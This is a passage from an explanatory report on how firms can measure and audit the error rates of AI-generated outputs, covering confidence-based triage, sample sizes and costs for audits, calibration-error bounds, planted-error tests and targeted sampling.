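| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17% | 83% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for errors that cluster on a receipt | 14% | 86% |
| 90% confidence, with each receipt as one observation | 6% | 94% |

The first row uses a better scoring model than the others, so the guarantee doesn't account for the whole difference. The method in the last row accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

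Three people then rechecked 149 accepted fields and found two errors, or 1.3%. Gurram argues that the automatic labels were too strict, since 21% of the fields they marked wrong on these receipts were correct. Correcting for this would lower an error rate of 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so most of the gap between 9.7% and 1.3% remains unexplained.

Better signals can greatly reduce the amount of human checking. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, tested two models on invoices and advertising orders, also with a 10% error limit. Using only the models' stated confidence, people would still have had to review at least 93% of the fields. Adding outside signals cut that share to between 28% and 51%. These signals included whether text-recognition software read the same value, whether the value was in the usual place for that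 field, and whether a second model agreed. Asking the same model five times did not replace these signals, because it often repeated its mistake.

Past human decisions are another useful signal. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini decide which changes in a cancer patient's drugs began a new stage of treatment. They estimated the chance that each decision was wrong from how often clinicians had overturned similar ones:

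chance of error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that type of drug change. If π is 10% and clinicians have overturned 3 of 10 similar decisions, the estimate is 3.4 / 14, or 24%. Clinicians review the patients with the least certain decisions first, and each review improves the later estimates.

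In simulations based on 136 patients, clinicians had to review 45% of patients to leave errors in only 5% of the whole group. They had to review 62% if they followed the model's stated confidence and 82% if they chose patients at random. The simulations stopped the review when the true error rate reached 5%, a point clinicians couldn't identify in practice.

How much human checking a triage system saves also depends on how often the reviewers succeed. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of business agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average review burden by 23 points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 policies tested could meet their target only by sending every case to a person.

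If reviewers can check only a fixed number of outputs, the order also matters. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and set a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking answers by risk alone and ranking them by risk, severity and ease of repair caught nearly the same number of errors. But the evidence supplied a definite correction for about 102 of the errors caught by the second ranking, compared with 43 for the first.

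### The price of an audit

Before a firm lets outputs pass without review, it needs evidence that few of them are wrong. It can get this directly by checking a random sample of the accepted outputs. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a firm that finds no errors in n checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If it finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

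| Error rate to rule out | Audits needed if none is wrong | Cost at $20 each | Audits needed if one is wrong | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $6,000 | 470 | $9,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $60,000 | 4,700 | $94,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $600,000 | 47,000 | $940,000 |

A good system can easily fail such an audit. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, 3,000 checks have only a 22% chance of finding no errors. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that auditors catch every one. The firm needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 if errors cluster as they did on Gurram's receipts, and 3,750 if auditors miss a fifth of errors.

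Measuring a checker's false acceptance rate costs more, because only wrong outputs provide information about it. With 300 wrong outputs, a firm can estimate a rate of 20% to within about 4.5 percentage points. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 300 takes about 30,000 human checks, which cost $600,000. Finding errors was much cheaper in the first section's worked example, where one output in ten was wrong.

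When errors are rare, even a poor checker can look accurate. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the items in a language test, but 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag had been right, the panel would have missed 69% of the faulty items.

A firm that only wants to know how often its generator is right may do better without a machine checker. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. It compared the human labels needed to correct for each judge's mistakes with the labels needed to audit the answers directly. Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, even without counting the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate the judge. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were right 84% of the time, but correcting for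 the wrong verdicts took four times as many labels as a direct audit.

### The Verification Tax

A firm needs to know whether its scores are calibrated if it wants to change its threshold later or estimate the expected loss from each output. An audit of accepted outputs doesn't show this. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how many labelled outputs are needed to estimate the *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If answers with 90% confidence are right 84% of the time, the gap at that level is six percentage points.

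Suppose an auditor labels m randomly chosen outputs from a model with error rate ε. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the calibration error more precisely than roughly:

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

L limits how quickly the gap can change between nearby confidence levels. If L is 1, the gaps at 0.90 and 0.95 can differ by at most five percentage points, so answers at one level provide some information about the other. If L is larger, the auditor needs more data at each level.

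With L = 1, an error rate of 1% and 3,000 labels, the formula gives 1.5 points, which is more than the error rate. Reducing that to one point takes about 10,000 labels. For a model with an error rate of 0.1%, getting to 0.1 points takes about a million labels, which would cost $20 million at $20 each. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theorem leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor.

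Wang sums this up as "better models are harder to audit", which is true only relative to the error rate. When the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the uncertainty with 3,000 labels falls from 1.5 percentage points to 0.7, but rises from 1.5 times the error rate to seven times.

The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, that many scores lie close to the model's true accuracy, and that the auditor can't choose which outputs to label. It covers the worst pattern of gaps that these assumptions allow, so a firm that knows its model's gaps follow a simple curve needs fewer labels. A firm with one fixed threshold doesn't need to estimate the calibration error, since it can audit the accepted outputs directly and use the 3/n rule.

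In a second theorem, Wang proves that methods that use no correct answers, such as self-checks and model judges, have a worst-case error of at least 50 points when estimating calibration, however many checks they run. The proof uses two models with identical outputs and confidence scores, one perfectly calibrated and the other off by 100 points, which cannot be told apart without correct answers. But a model that is off by 100 points is, for example, always certain and always wrong, and any firm that has checked a few outputs can rule that out.

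Wang describes this result as showing that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration. Self-checks can still help a reviewer decide where to start, because more confident answers were more often correct in Wang's data. But the theorem shows that the model's scores can't establish how far to trust them, so somebody has to supply correct answers.

### Cheaper evidence and when it fails

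A firm can test a checker with planted errors instead of searching for rare real ones. It takes outputs that people have confirmed as correct, inserts a mistake into each and counts how many the checker accepts. If confirming and altering an output costs $40, 300 planted errors cost $12,000, compared with $600,000 for finding 300 real ones. The same test works on human reviewers, provided that somebody removes the planted errors before anyone relies on the outputs.

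The result is useful only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. They are often easier, as Gemma's were when researchers supplied the wrong answers. The mix of errors also matters. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the ranking that considered repair left only 7% of altered numbers unreviewed but missed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. A test with only altered numbers would have made that ranking look excellent. Planted errors also tend to be far more common than natural ones, which probably keeps reviewers more alert than they would normally be. Ahuja, for example, put a discrepancy in half of the reconciliation cases. Planting errors also can't show how often the generator makes errors on its own.

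In targeted sampling, people look for natural errors where they are most likely. Suppose 30,000 outputs contain 300 errors, and a checker flags 1,000 outputs that include 240 of them. People check all the flagged outputs for $20,000 and a random 3,000 of the other 29,000 for $60,000. They should find about six errors in the random sample, which would suggest that the checker missed about 58. The total cost is $80,000, compared with $600,000 for checking every output. But the estimate of the false acceptance rate is imprecise, because six errors are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 8% to 34%.

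This method fails if the firm skips the random sample and checks only flagged or low-confidence outputs, because it learns nothing about confident mistakes. Dividing the checks badly also wastes money. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and used 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy. The estimate was typically off by 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more labels, but by 4.6 points when every group got the same number. Random sampling that ignored confidence would have given an error of about 2.8 points. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends having a model rate every item and collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the model predicts people's ratings poorly.

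The third way to reduce the cost is to spread one audit over many outputs. A $60,000 audit adds $20 per output if the firm accepts 3,000, but only six cents if it accepts a million. If triage lets half of the outputs pass, the firm must process 6,000 before 3,000 are available to audit, so it saves nothing on those. If only 17% pass, as in the second row of Gurram's results, it must process about 17,500.

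Reuse works only while the generator, the checker and the kind of work stay the same. Gurram repeated the procedure with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B on receipts from the same collection, setting new thresholds from new labels. Errors stayed within 10% on average, but the share of fields accepted fell from 33% to 17% and 15% respectively. A firm that kept its old threshold would have had no assurance that errors stayed within that limit. Even a stronger generator can be a problem, because its errors may be harder to catch. Alves and Vermeersch found that their best scoring method worked much less well on unfamiliar sets of questions, and *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) concludes that a firm needs fresh human labels before it uses corrected confidence scores for a new population.

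A firm can detect such changes, though slowly, by continuing to check a small random share of accepted outputs. Suppose it audits 1% of accepted outputs and an update to the generator raises their error rate from 0.1% to 1%. The firm would need about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. By then it will have accepted 30,000 outputs, about 300 of them wrong. Repeating the full audit after every update avoids that delay, but with quarterly updates it would cost $240,000 a year.
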